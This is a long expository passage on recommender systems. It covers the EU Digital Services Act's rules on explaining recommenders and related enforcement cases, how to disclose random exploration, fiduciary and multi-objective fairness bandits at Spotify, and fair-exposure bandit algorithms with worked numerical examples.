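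Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Smaller platforms need not offer any choice. *Navigating the Digital Services Act* (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024) notes that this weakens Article 27, because a platform that lists no options in its terms does not have to build a control for choosing between them. The paper also reports that Instagram and TikTok explained their recommenders but did not let users adjust the parameters, and that both linked to the explanations from their terms instead of including them there, which may not comply.

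### Enforcement up to late 2026

In 2024 Reviglio and Fabbri saw no sign of official guidelines on how to apply the two articles, so the enforcement cases are the best evidence of what regulators expect. AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, accepted binding commitments in June 2025 (Chapman, 2025, *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*). According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, the company must explain in its terms, in its transparency centre and on the search results page how it recommends products. The explanation on the search results page is the most useful, since few shoppers read terms and conditions. AliExpress must also let people make choices about personalisation for each recommender, with or without an account. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in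 July 2026, but its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) attributes the fine to failures over illegal and unsafe products, not to Article 27.

In February 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein. Euronews (2026) reported that they partly concern how Shein explains the main parameters of its recommender systems and whether it offers an option without profiling. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into Meta in May. *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) says the regulator suspects that the design of both apps may steer people away from the feed without profiling, and mentions fines of up to 6% of turnover. A Dutch appeal court ruled against Meta on similar grounds in March. The campaign network EDRi complains in *Ireland investigates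 Meta for breaching the DSA* that Meta then changed the apps only in the Netherlands. Meta denies any breach and told the Irish Examiner that it announced a non-profiling option in 2023.

These cases are about profiling, users' choices and whether an explanation is available. They give an operator little help in deciding whether exploration is a main parameter.

### A disclosure for an exploring recommender

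Whether an operator must tell users about exploration probably depends on how much the system explores. In Bart's live test, Spotify's home page explored 10% of the time, and chance was the most significant criterion for those choices. An operator that explores 1.5% of the time, like Spotify's newer bandit, could argue that exploration is minor. Article 27 sets no percentage. Still, an operator can mention exploration in a sentence or two, and leaving it out makes the explanation wrong for some of what people see.

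Suppose a music platform uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 on a shortlist of 100 playlists. Its terms could include something like this:

> For about nine in ten of the playlists we recommend, we choose the one you seem most likely to play. We base this choice mainly on what you have played in the past 90 days, and less on the time of day and your device. We give your listening the most weight because it is the best predictor of what you will play next. For about one in ten, we pick at random from 100 playlists that match your language and country. We do this to learn whether people like playlists that few have heard, and we record whether you play them. You can switch off random picks, or all personalisation, with the button above the playlists.

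The operator should test the claim that listening history predicts best, for example by removing each input from the model in turn and measuring how much worse the predictions get. The operator should also mention the shortlist, because "We pick at random" alone would suggest that any playlist on the platform could appear, when an earlier step has excluded most of them. An auditor could check the figure of one in ten against the propensities that the system logs.

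The law does not require operators to let users turn off random picks, and offering that option affects what the system learns. Listeners who turn exploration off are shown only their predicted favourite playlist. Every other playlist has a propensity of zero for them, so the log has no data on how they would have responded to it. If cautious listeners opt out more often, the data from random picks will over-represent adventurous ones. The operator can correct for this only as far as its user data distinguish the two groups.

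### Labelling an item that the system picked at random

Article 27 covers the terms and conditions, not the heading over a playlist. A misleading heading more plausibly falls under Article 25, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, though how it applies to such headings is unsettled.

If a recommender chooses among ten playlists with ε = 0.1, it picks one at random in 10% of views and shows the predicted favourite in the rest. The favourite therefore appears in 91% of all views, including the 1% in which it was picked at random. If every playlist is labelled "Because you like jazz", the label gives the wrong cause in about 1% of the favourite's views and in every view of the other nine. This is easy to fix in code, because the server makes the random draw and can change the heading to "Picked at random" when it does.

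The honest heading "Picked at random" complicates the experiment. If every random pick carries it and no other recommendation does, the system learns how playlists do under that heading, not under the one they would have later. In Bart's data, the stream rate for the same playlist usually depended on its label. A description such as "Jazz playlist", used for random and predicted picks alike, avoids the problem and is always true, but it doesn't tell users why the playlist was recommended. An operator could instead put exploratory items in a separate row with its own heading, as the non-profit lender Kiva did for neglected loans.

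Other exploration methods are harder to describe. An upper-confidence-bound system may show a new article purely because of its uncertainty bonus, like the article with no clicks that scored 0.25 in the earlier example. The accurate label would be "We don't know much about this one yet". With Thompson sampling, every choice combines an estimate with a random draw, so the system has no separate set of random picks to label.

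### When the model itself can give a reason

A recommendation that exploits a prediction can also come with a false explanation. The simplest version of Bart's reward model is a logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. But that version ranks playlists in the same order for every user, so a user's love of jazz can never be why a jazz playlist ranked above a pop one, and the explanation "Because you like jazz" would always be false.

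LinUCB, the algorithm in the Yahoo study, has a separate set of weights for each article. If the weight on "listens to jazz" is large for the jazz playlist and small for the pop one, the label is true, and an engineer can verify it from the two weights. But if most jazz listeners also play blues, ridge regression splits the weight between the two inputs, and each looks less important than it is. Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in music recommender systems*, caution against assuming that linear models are always interpretable.

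A factorisation machine can learn that jazz listeners prefer jazz playlists, but the individual numbers it stores have no meaning. Suppose that "listens to jazz" has the list (0.8, 0.4) and "jazz playlist" has (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product, the strength of the interaction, is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. If we rotate every list in the model by a quarter turn, these two become (−0.4, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product is still 0.8 and every prediction is unchanged, so the first number does not measure "jazziness". The interaction strengths can be interpreted, but there are many of them. A recommendation with 30 active inputs has 435 pairs, and a third-order model adds 4,060 triples, so any short label must leave out nearly all of them.

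When a separate method writes the explanation after the recommendation is made, someone also has to check that it is faithful to the model, as Afchar and colleagues note. *Explainable Next-Purchase Recommendations* (Mozolewski, Zych and colleagues, 2025) shows why. It describes a film recommender whose model learns 19 hidden factors. A later step matches each factor to the film genre it correlates with most, using no genre twice. The system recommended *Star Wars* to a simulated user and gave the reason as a "strong preference for War, Animation, and Crime". None of the five films in that user's history is listed as Animation or Crime, and neither is *Star Wars*. The system also recommends one little-known film at random, partly to sell more neglected stock, and a faithful explanation of that recommendation would have to include this motive.

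### Who benefits from an explanation

Even accurate explanations help some people more than others. In *To Explain or not to Explain* (2019), Millecamp, Htun and colleagues built two versions of a music recommender on Spotify's data. In both, people chose an artist and set sliders for qualities such as energy and tempo. One version also had a "Why" button that opened a bar chart comparing each song with the slider settings, and a scatter plot of all the recommended songs. Participants used both versions, in varied order, to make a playlist of 15 songs for a fun or a relaxing activity. Of the 105 people who completed the online study, the researchers excluded 34 for inconsistent answers, leaving 71.

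The effect of explanations on people's confidence in their playlists depended on their need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking (p = 0.003). People with low scores were more confident with explanations, while the highest-scoring quarter were more confident without them. Some of the high scorers said the reasons were already obvious. One saw why the system kept suggesting unwanted songs and concluded that "it is not my mistake, but an arbitrary algorithmic decision". That explanation arguably succeeded, although this reaction would lower the system's score in a survey of trust.

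The only average difference the researchers report between the versions is that people played fewer songs per minute when they had explanations. They may have used the charts to judge songs faster, or spent the time reading the charts. Each quarter of the sample had only about 18 people, and 63 of the 71 described themselves as confident with new technology, so the result might not hold for a general audience. The researchers suggest letting users decide whether to see explanations and how detailed they should be. Neither this study nor Balog and Radlinski's film experiment included items picked at random, so neither shows how people react when told that an item was chosen at random.

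### Experimenting on people

Telling users that a system experiments on them does not limit how poor their recommendations can be. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas and colleagues argue that systems that experiment autonomously raise social and ethical questions beyond the familiar controversies over tests on social media. They consider these questions urgent where many people depend on the service, as in transport and health care. An A/B test normally has an end date and someone who approved it, whereas a bandit can experiment indefinitely and automatically selects who gets the less promising option.

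*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) proposes a guarantee for each user. In its model, users arrive one at a time and the system recommends one arm to each. An arm's reward is unknown until someone tries it, and is then fixed and the same for everyone. Without the recommender, every user would choose the default arm, which has the highest expected reward before any arm is tried. A strict fiduciary would always recommend the arm that currently looks best, and so would learn almost nothing. At the other extreme, a system can try every arm on the first few users, who may do badly so that later users benefit.

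The compromise is ex-ante individual rationality. The system may choose by lottery, provided that

Σ p(a) × E[reward of a | what the system knows] ≥ E[reward of the default | what the system knows]

where p(a) is the probability of recommending arm a. So no user faces a lottery that the system expects to be worse for them than the default.

In the paper's example, the default gives a reward that is a whole number from 0 to 30, a second arm 0 to 20 and a third 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The average rewards are 15, 10 and 5. The first user must get the default. Suppose it gives 8. The system may now use the second arm, because its average is above 8. It may not use the third by itself, but it can choose between the two by lottery if 10p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 8, where p is the second arm's probability. The third can therefore have a probability of up to 40%. The lottery is useful because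 the order matters. If the system tries the second arm first and gets 8 or less, no permitted lottery can include the third. If it tries the third first and gets a low reward, it can still try the second.

A good discovery allows more exploration. If the second arm gives a reward of 9, the system can give later users the third arm with probability 1/4, because their expected reward is still 9 × 3/4 + 5 × 1/4 = 8. The algorithm, Fiduciary Explore & Exploit, works out the best order of tests in advance, then uses any such surplus to explore the remaining arms. As the number of users grows, its total reward approaches the maximum possible under this guarantee.

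The guarantee can also permanently stop the system from learning. If the default's reward is 12, the system is never allowed to try the second arm, although there is a 38% chance that its reward is higher. One test would lower one user's reward by 2 points on average, and each later user would gain about 1.7 points on average. In this example, the default's reward is between 11 and 19 about 29% of the time, and the guarantee then blocks a test that could have found something better. Bahar and colleagues show that in the worst cases the loss grows with the number of possible reward levels. In a milder case, with evenly spread rewards and a default expected to be only slightly better, the reward from unrestricted exploration is at most 8/7 of the reward under the guarantee, or about 14% higher.

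They also define a stricter guarantee, ex-post individual rationality, under which every arm in the lottery must be expected to do at least as well as the default. It can reduce the total reward much further, but it makes an honest label easier to write. The system could tell each user, "We expect this to suit you at least as well as your usual choice, but we are not sure." Under the weaker guarantee, that label would be false for a user whose lottery selected the third arm.

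The proofs cover only fixed rewards, but an operator can apply the same condition to click rates as a rough check. Suppose a popularity list gets streams from 5% of views, the predicted favourite from 7% and a random item from 3%. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 then averages 6.6%, and it would do at least as well as the list for any ε up to 0.5. It fails the stricter version of the condition, because a random item's predicted rate is lower than the list's. Both checks require the operator to know how people would do without the recommender. The operator can find out by showing the popularity list to a small random group, who still get the default that the guarantee promises.

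## Spotify's artists: trading relevance against fairness

Bahar and colleagues propose guarantees that protect the people who receive recommendations. A music service also decides which artists those people hear, and artists depend on that decision for their audience. Listeners benefit from a larger catalogue, and artists have more reason to release music on a service with a larger audience. But their interests can conflict in a single recommendation. If a listener wants a hit, giving them one takes a slot that could have gone to a lesser-known artist.

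In *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (2018), Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues estimated how much listener satisfaction Spotify would lose by recommending artists more fairly. In 2020, Rishabh Mehrotra, Niannan Xue and Mounia Lalmas presented a bandit that optimizes for several goals at once.

### Scoring a set of tracks

The 2018 study recommends sets of tracks, such as playlists. Each set has a relevance score, which predicts how well it matches a given listener's tastes, and a fairness score, which is the same for every listener. To compute the fairness score, the researchers sort artists into tiers by popularity, count how many of the set's tracks come from each tier, and add up the square roots of the counts:

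fairness(set) = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √n_K

Here n₁ is the number of tracks by artists in the first tier, and so on up to the last tier, K. Suppose a set has four tracks and there are three tiers. If two tracks come from the top tier and one from each of the others (2-1-1), the score is 1.41 + 1 + 1 = 3.41. If all four come from the top tier (4-0-0), the score is √4 = 2. Because of the square root, each further track from the same tier adds less to the score. The first adds 1, the second 0.41, the third 0.32 and the fourth 0.27.

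### Policies for choosing a set

The researchers compared several policies that use these two scores. The table gives an invented example with three candidate sets for one listener. The last column divides each fairness score by 3.41, the highest possible, so both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Set | Tracks from top, middle and bottom tiers | Relevance | Fairness | Fairness, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
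| All stars | 4-0-0 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Mostly stars | 3-1-0 | 0.74 | 2.73 | 0.80 |
| Mixed | 2-1-1 | 0.50 | 3.41 | 1.00 |

A policy that considers only relevance picks the all-star set, and a policy that considers only fairness picks the mixed set, whoever is listening. A weighted mix picks the set with the highest value of

(1 − β) × relevance + β × fairness

where β sets how much fairness counts. With β = 0.3, the mostly-stars set wins with 0.76, against 0.74 for the all-star set and 0.65 for the mixed one. With β = 0.7, the mixed set wins with 0.85, although it suits this listener much less well.

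The guaranteed-relevance policy prevents that outcome by picking the fairest set that meets a minimum relevance. With a minimum of 0.7, it chooses the mostly-stars set. The operator knows the worst match a listener can get, whereas under the weighted mix a high fairness score can make up for a very poor match. The drawback is that the policy will lower relevance as far as the minimum for even a tiny gain in fairness. If another set scored 0.71 on relevance and 0.81 on fairness, the policy would choose it over the mostly-stars set.

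The adaptive policy accounts for how well each listener tolerates fair sets. A listener who has responded well to unfamiliar artists might get the mixed set, while someone who usually skips them might get the all-star set.

*KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 3* (Mehrotra and Carterette, 2020) also lists a probabilistic policy, which randomly uses either relevance or fairness to choose recommendations. It is a useful benchmark because the resulting loss of relevance is easy to calculate.

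### What the logs suggest

Mehrotra and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate, from logged data rather than live tests, how satisfied listeners would have been under each policy. They concluded that policies which optimise both relevance and fairness can make recommendations much fairer "without noticeable decline in user satisfaction".

The simplest compromise is to choose at random, in each session, between the fairest set and the most relevant one. Suppose that always picking the fairest set would lower satisfaction by 30%. Picking it in 10% of sessions would then lower satisfaction by about 3% on average, and picking it in 50% would lower it by 15%. A better policy has to lose less satisfaction for the same gain in fairness, which it can do only by finding sets that are both fair and satisfying. Such sets are likely to exist, partly because the relevance score is only a prediction,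 so a somewhat fairer set with a lower score may satisfy the listener just as well.

The estimates have three main limits. They are least reliable for sets that the logging policy rarely showed, and the fairest sets may be among these. They also describe responses to one set at a time, whereas a live policy would change what a listener hears week after week, and people might grow to like the unfamiliar artists or tire of them. Finally, the fairness score depends only on which tracks the system shows, so a set with two unknown artists scores the same whether every listener skips them or plays them to the end.

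The adaptive policy would also play lesser-known artists more often to listeners with varied tastes and even less often to listeners who prefer stars. This may be best for satisfaction, but it could create another feedback loop. Suppose a listener has been shown only two sets with unfamiliar artists and skipped both on a busy morning. If the policy then assigns this listener a low tolerance for unfamiliar artists, it will show few such sets and collect little evidence that could correct the mistake.

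### Giving the weakest goal the most weight

A weighted mix can favor a playlist that fails entirely on one goal if it does well enough on another. Suppose a hits playlist scores 0.6 for the listener and 0.3 for artist exposure, and a discovery playlist scores 0.1 for the listener and 0.9 for artist exposure. With equal weights, the discovery playlist wins 1.0 to 0.9, even though the listener would probably dislike it.

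The bandit that Mehrotra, Xue and Lalmas built uses a different rule, the Generalized Gini Index, which belongs to a family of measures of inequality. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

G(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + w_D x₍D₎, where x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍D₎ and w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D > 0

D is the number of goals. With weights of 1 and 1/2, the hits playlist gets 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.60 and the discovery playlist gets 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. The hits playlist now wins, although its scores have the lower sum. Moving a little from a higher score to a lower one always raises the index, a property economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle. If the hits playlist's scores changed from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4, its index would rise from 0.60 to 0.65.

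The bandit applies the index to the average scores over many sessions, so the strengths of one playlist can offset the weaknesses of another. If the system shows the hits playlist in 73% of sessions and the discovery playlist in 27%, both goals average about 0.46. The index is then 0.46 + 0.46/2, or about 0.70, which is higher than either playlist achieves alone. The bandit therefore learns a probability for each playlist instead of choosing a single best one. Choosing playlists at random also produces the propensities that off-policy evaluation needs.

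In this example, the listener's average score falls from 0.60 under the hits playlist to 0.46 under the best mixture. The index does not prevent this drop, because listener satisfaction is only one of the goals it combines. If a policy based on the index leaves listeners no worse off, that is because some of the available playlists suit both listeners and artists.

The units used to score each goal also affect which one the bandit favors. Suppose 5% of recommendations lead to a stream and 25% of the recommended tracks are by artists who are not men. The scores are 0.05 and 0.25, so streams are the weakest goal and get the largest weight. If an engineer divides the stream rate by the highest rate the service could reach, say 6%, streams score 0.83 and the largest weight moves to artist exposure, though neither percentage has changed. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as doing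 badly on each goal before the index can find the weakest one.

### How the bandit learns

Spotify's patent for the method, *Systems and methods for selecting content* (2023), treats each user session as one round and each playlist as one arm. According to Mehrotra and Carterette, the bandit starts by giving every playlist the same probability. In each session, it then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the context, which includes the listener's tastes, the features of each playlist, the listener's past interactions with it, and the time.
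2. It predicts each playlist's score on every goal. It does this with ridge regression, the method that LinUCB uses to predict clicks.
3. It adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent, a series of small steps that each raise the index.
4. It draws a playlist using these probabilities, records how it did on each goal, and updates the predictions.

The two-playlist example shows how the third step works. With equal probabilities, the listener's goal averages 0.35 and artist exposure averages 0.60. The listener's goal has the lower average, so it gets a weight of 1 and artist exposure gets a weight of 1/2. With these weights, the hits playlist scores 0.6 + 0.3/2 = 0.75 and the discovery playlist scores 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, so the bandit moves probability towards the hits playlist. Once the probability of the hits playlist passes 73%, artist exposure has the lower average, the weights swap,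 and the bandit moves probability back.

The approach builds on *Multi-objective Bandits* by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), who optimised the same index without using context. They proved that their algorithm's average regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. The 2020 bandit uses context but had no comparable proof. Do, Dohmatob and colleagues (2022) later supplied an algorithm with one in *Contextual Bandits with Concave Rewards, and an Application to Fair Ranking*. They also reran the 2020 bandit on its own simulated tests, with 50 arms and either 5 or 20 goals. The two methods performed about equally well and settled after roughly 100 rounds. They probably learned this quickly because the simulation needs little exploration, as Do and colleagues found, so the result doesn't show how much traffic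 a real service would need.

### The experiments with artist gender

Mehrotra, Xue and Lalmas tested the bandit on simulated data and on music recommendation data from Spotify. The tutorial summarises three experiments and reports no live test.

In one of them, all the goals concerned listeners: clicks, streaming time, songs played and a business measure of streams. Optimising all of them together did better on each measure than optimising that measure alone. Considering the other measures can increase clicks because a real system has only noisy estimates of each playlist's click rate. A system that knew the true rates could not gain clicks this way. Spotify's patent reports strong positive correlations between the listener measures, so a playlist that looks good on all of them is less likely to owe its high predicted click rate to luck.

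Another experiment added a goal that competes with these, the exposure of artists by gender, which the patent defines as the percentage of tracks in a set whose main artist is not a man. The researchers found significant gains in gender exposure without a loss in the listener measures, and the tutorial concludes that the goals are "not necessarily a zero-sum game". The bandit also beat an epsilon-greedy method that pursued the same goals, so the way a system combines and explores its goals affects how much they conflict.

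In the patent, gender exposure was only weakly negatively correlated with the listener measures, so many playlists did well on both. This helps to explain why adding the exposure goal reduced the listener measures so little. If a listener's two best playlists have predicted stream rates of 20.0% and 19.9%, choosing the second because it has more tracks by women lowers that listener's expected streams by half a percent, a smaller difference than the model can predict accurately.

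### Does fairness have to cost satisfaction?

Evidence from outside Spotify suggests that the trade-off between relevance and fairness depends on how much fairness an operator requires and how many items it shows. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested an earlier finding that a platform can guarantee exposure to every producer without making recommendations worse for consumers. In their example, a platform with 10 artists recommends one song to each of 1,000 listeners. If tastes vary enough, every listener can get their favourite while each artist reaches at least 100 people.

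The team repeated the exercise with film ratings from MovieLens, product reviews from Amazon and simulated data. They guaranteed every producer a minimum number of recommendations and raised this minimum in steps to the highest level that could be met for all producers at once. When each consumer got one recommendation, the guarantee barely reduced average relevance. With ten recommendations each and the strictest guarantee, average relevance fell by 15–25%.

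The result for single recommendations is partly due to the numbers of users and films. The full MovieLens data cover 943 users and 1,680 films, so if each user gets one recommendation, some films aren't shown to anyone. No minimum above zero can then be guaranteed for every film, and the guarantee requires nothing. With ten recommendations each, there are 9,430 slots, enough to show every film to five people, so the system has to find five viewers even for films that hardly anyone wants to see.

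The trade-off also depends on how much listeners' tastes overlap. Suppose every listener's favourite is a different local band, but their next nine choices are the same nine stars. With one slot each, everyone gets their favourite and exposure is already even. With ten slots, the stars fill nine of them, and giving other artists more exposure means replacing tracks that listeners prefer. Seputis and colleagues conclude that fairness doesn't make recommendations worse when preferences are diverse, but does when people want the same things. They also found that moderate fairness guarantees could raise simulated sales because popular products sold out less quickly, a benefit that doesn't apply to music because songs don't sell out.

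Do and colleagues found a much smaller trade-off. They built a bandit that ranks ten items for each user and penalises inequality in how often users see each item. On listening data from Last.fm, it gave items almost equal exposure with little loss to users. But their test used only the 50 most active users and the 50 most-played items, so the system never had to promote obscure artists. It also ran for five million rounds, or about 100,000 rankings per user. Seputis and colleagues used catalogues of 1,000 to 10,000 items, which are closer in size to a music service's but still far smaller.

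Both studies are offline. The best live evidence from Spotify concerns podcasts and comes from a bandit that Feijer and colleagues built to choose the mix of music and podcasts on the home page. A small neural network learns from two weeks of logs which mix a listener is likely to respond to at a given time and on a given device. In offline tests, the first row on the page matched what people went on to stream more often than it did under calibration to their last 90 days of listening. The match improved by 25.6% for podcasts and 7.2% overall, with no change for music. The bandit also beat a method that draws from a fixed mix of content, by 16.6% for podcasts and 2.8% overall.

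The live test confirmed the direction of these results. Besides the gains in podcast streams and total listening described earlier, the share of users who started a stream from the home page rose by 1.54%. Podcasts gained without a loss to listeners, presumably because the older method had shown podcasts at the wrong times. But the system shows more podcasts only where listeners respond to them, and it does not guarantee any particular podcaster exposure. The test therefore shows that giving more exposure to neglected content can help both creators and listeners, but not how much listeners would lose if creators were guaranteed more exposure than listeners want.

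Spotify's later work on music treats conflict between goals as normal. *Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that orders tracks while balancing the goals of listeners, artists and the platform. Designers can control how much one goal loses for the sake of the others. A live test at the lender Kiva, covered in a later section, also contradicts the idea that fairness comes without losses on other goals.

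On this evidence, an operator can probably make its recommendations somewhat fairer with little loss of relevance by choosing among items that are almost equally relevant. Going further is likely to reduce relevance quickly, and the loss is greater in a large catalogue with a few dominant stars. The operator can use logs to estimate roughly where the loss begins to rise on its service, but only a live test can show whether listeners' behaviour changes over months.

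### Is spreading plays across tiers fairness or diversity?

The fairness score in the 2018 study measures the variety within one listener's set, which is diversity rather than provider fairness. Provider fairness concerns what artists get, and recommendations can be diverse for each listener but still unfair to artists.

Suppose a service recommends four tracks to each of 10,000 listeners. If everyone gets the same mixed set (2-1-1), every set has the maximum fairness score of 3.41, yet at most four artists share all 40,000 slots. If each listener instead gets four tracks from their favourite tier, every set scores only 2, even if the tracks are spread over thousands of artists.

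The score also treats all tiers alike, with no extra credit for helping artists whom listeners seldom hear. Four tracks by unknown artists score 2, the same as four by stars. The score doesn't affect which artists within a tier get the slots, either. If relevance decides this, a dozen of the better-known artists could take the whole share of a tier that contains thousands.

A system can compute such a score quickly for one set because it doesn't need to know what other listeners received, and researchers can easily combine the score with off-policy evaluation. Tiers also need far less data than a record of exposure for each artist. If sets differ enough between listeners, a policy that spreads slots across tiers will probably bring more attention to lesser-known artists as a group. The operator can check this by counting each artist's views over a month.

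Do and colleagues build that count into the objective. Their bandit maximises

(average user utility) − β × (inequality of exposure between items)

and measures inequality with an unnormalised Gini index, which adds up the differences in exposure between all pairs of items and divides by twice the number of items. If users see one of two items 90% of the time and the other 10%, the inequality is (0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.4. If they see each half the time, it is zero. Because the system keeps a running total across all users, it can raise the score of any item that has had too little exposure so far. Serving the same mixed set to everyone would do badly on this measure. Do and colleagues keep this objective separate from the 2020 bandit's, which is fair only between measures such as clicks and streams.

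Researchers do not use "fairness" and "diversity" consistently. The poster *Target aware aggregate diversification in recommendation* has "diversification" in its title but calls balance between items of high, middle and low popularity "popularity fairness". It also notes that "the system defines what is fair", meaning that the operator chooses the target shares. Spotify's patent lists the share of tracks by artists who are not men as diversity, while Mehrotra and Carterette's tutorial presents the same goal as a business objective.

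The label matters because the mathematics works for any goal. The patent also gives the example of a platform promoting certain niche artists, and it allows for advertisers' promotional goals. The bandit would handle a paid campaign exactly as it handles gender exposure. An operator that claims to treat artists fairly therefore has to justify its goal, for example by explaining which artists have had too little exposure and why they deserve more.

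A survey of fairness in recommendation and search by Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) lists several features of these systems that complicate fairness, including the number of groups with a stake in the results, the central role of personalisation, and the way users respond to what they see. Popularity tiers illustrate the last of these. An artist may be in the bottom tier because few people would enjoy the music, or because the recommender has rarely shown it. The square-root score treats the two cases alike. An alternative is to give each artist exposure in proportion to merit, but then the system has to learn how much people like artists it has rarely shown.

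## An algorithm that guarantees each item a fair share of views

Suppose a music service has one slot on its front page and two songs to choose from. 10% of viewers click on the first song and 9% click on the second. An ordinary bandit shows both at first but eventually shows the first almost every time, because showing the second yields 0.01 fewer clicks per view on average.

With Thompson sampling this happens gradually. If each song has had 1,000 views and exactly the expected number of clicks, the bandit picks the first song about 78% of the time. At 10,000 views each, it picks the first song about 99% of the time, because the click rates are estimated more precisely even though the gap between them is the same. The second musician then loses nearly the whole audience because of a difference of one click per hundred views. Upper-confidence-bound methods also end up picking the first song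 almost every time as their bonuses shrink.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) call this a winner-takes-all allocation in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* and warn that it may drive deserving artists out of business. They change the bandit's goal so that each item's share of views is proportional to its merit.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

A merit function f turns an item's expected reward μ, here its click rate, into a positive number. A policy is fair if an item's share of views divided by its merit comes to the same figure for every item. Only one policy satisfies this:

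π*(a) = f(μₐ) / (f(μ₁) + f(μ₂) + … + f(μ_K))

Here π*(a) is item a's share of views, and K is the number of items. If merit is the click rate, the first song gets 0.10/0.19, or 52.6% of views, and the second gets 47.4%. The average click rate is then 9.53%, so the service gets about 4.7% fewer clicks than if it always showed the first song. Over 100,000 views, it loses 474 clicks, and the second song gains about 47,400 views.

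A steeper merit function gives the better song a larger share of views. If merit is the tenth power of the click rate, the first song has 2.87 times the merit of the second, so it gets about 74% of views and the second gets 26%. The loss falls to about 2.6%. The operator has to choose the function, because the mathematics does not determine which one is fair.

The choice matters far more in a large catalogue. The table also includes a case with one song that 10% of viewers click and 99 songs that 1% click each.

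| Merit | Two songs: share of the better one | Two songs: clicks lost | 100 songs: share of the best one | 100 songs: clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 52.6% | 4.7% | 9.2% | 82% |
| Click rate cubed | 57.8% | 4.2% | 91.0% | 8% |
| Click rate to the tenth power | 74.1% | 2.6% | almost 100% | almost none |

Sharing views in proportion to click rate loses few clicks when there are two similar songs, but it loses many when most songs are weak. Using the tenth power of the click rate avoids that loss and still protects a close rival's share, but the 99 weaker songs get almost no views.

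### How the algorithm learns the shares

The operator doesn't know the click rates in advance, so Wang and colleagues adapted familiar bandits to learn them. The version built on Thompson sampling repeats four steps:

1. It draws a plausible click rate for each item from that item's distribution.
2. It applies the merit function to the draws and converts the results into shares.
3. It picks an item at random, using the shares as probabilities.
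4. It records whether the user clicked and updates the distribution of the item shown.

If the draws for the two songs are 11% and 8%, ordinary Thompson sampling shows the first song. The fair version shows the first with probability 0.11/0.19, or 58%, and the second with probability 42%.

The upper-confidence-bound version keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item. It searches those ranges for the combination of rates that would earn the fair policy the most clicks, then sets each item's share of views from those rates. Suppose the range is 8–12% for the first song and 5–13% for the second, which has had fewer views. The best combination is 12% and 13%, so the second song gets 13/25, or 52% of views, until more data narrow its range. This search is a hard optimisation problem that the researchers solved only approximately, whereas the Thompson version needs no search.

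Both versions can also use context, in which case they learn one set of weights for all items and compute each item's merit separately for each user. A jazz song therefore gets a larger share of jazz listeners' views.

### Reward regret and fairness regret

Ordinary regret would count every view of the second song as a loss. Wang and colleagues instead compare the system with the fair policy, using two measures:

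reward regret = sum over all views of (fair policy's expected reward − expected reward of the policy used)

fairness regret = sum over all views and all items of |fair share − share used|

Suppose the system shows the two songs 60% and 40% of the time, when the fair shares are 52.6% and 47.4%. Each view then adds 0.074 + 0.074, or about 0.15, to the fairness regret. The reward regret falls slightly, because the unfair policy has an average reward of 9.60%, compared with 9.53% for the fair policy. An ordinary bandit that has settled on the first song adds 0.95 to the fairness regret with every view.

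For the fair algorithms, reward regret provably grows no faster than √(KT) and fairness regret no faster than (L/γ)√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. T is the number of views, L is the steepest slope of the merit function and γ is the smallest merit any item can have. The average regret per view therefore shrinks towards zero as the views add up. L and γ matter because a small error in a click rate becomes a large error in the shares if the function is steep or the merits are close to zero. If the slope has no upper limit, or merit has no lower limit above zero, every algorithm provably has some problem on which its fairness regret averages at least 0.015 per view.

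For realistic click rates, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If merit is the click rate and the weakest song gets clicks on 1% of its views, L/γ is 100. With 100 songs and a million views, √(KT) is 10,000, so the bound is about a million before the logarithmic factors. The largest possible fairness regret is 2 per view, or two million in total, and the logarithmic factors raise the bound to at least that. The theorem therefore guarantees that the shares become fair eventually, but not within a million views.

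### What the experiments showed

The first experiments used a public biology data set with 2,417 examples, each belonging to one or more of 14 classes. Each class was an arm, and the bandit received a reward of 1 when it picked a class to which the example belonged. After 2,000 rounds, the ordinary bandits gave many arms too little exposure. After two million rounds, they gave nearly all the exposure to one arm, although another had only slightly less merit. The fair versions converged to giving each arm its fair share.

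A simple fair version of epsilon-greedy, which computes the shares from its current estimates, did surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the fair policy is random, so following it already provides some exploration. The upper-confidence-bound version earned the highest rewards in one test, partly because it was less fair than the Thompson sampling version. In the tests with context, fairness regret no longer levelled off, probably because the linear model didn't match the data.

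The team also replayed the news logs that Yahoo's researchers had used to test LinUCB. They tuned the algorithms on one day and reported results for the next. Reward regret settled quickly, but fairness regret did not because the articles' click rates changed over time, while the theory assumes they are fixed.

These tests used exponential merit functions, f(μ) = exp(cμ), with c = 10 for the Yahoo data. If article click rates ran from 2% to 8%, the best article would have only 1.8 times the merit of the worst, so the fair policy would be close to a random choice. An algorithm could approach that policy easily, but would lose many clicks by doing so. The experiment shows that the algorithms can track the shares they are given, not that a news site would want those shares.

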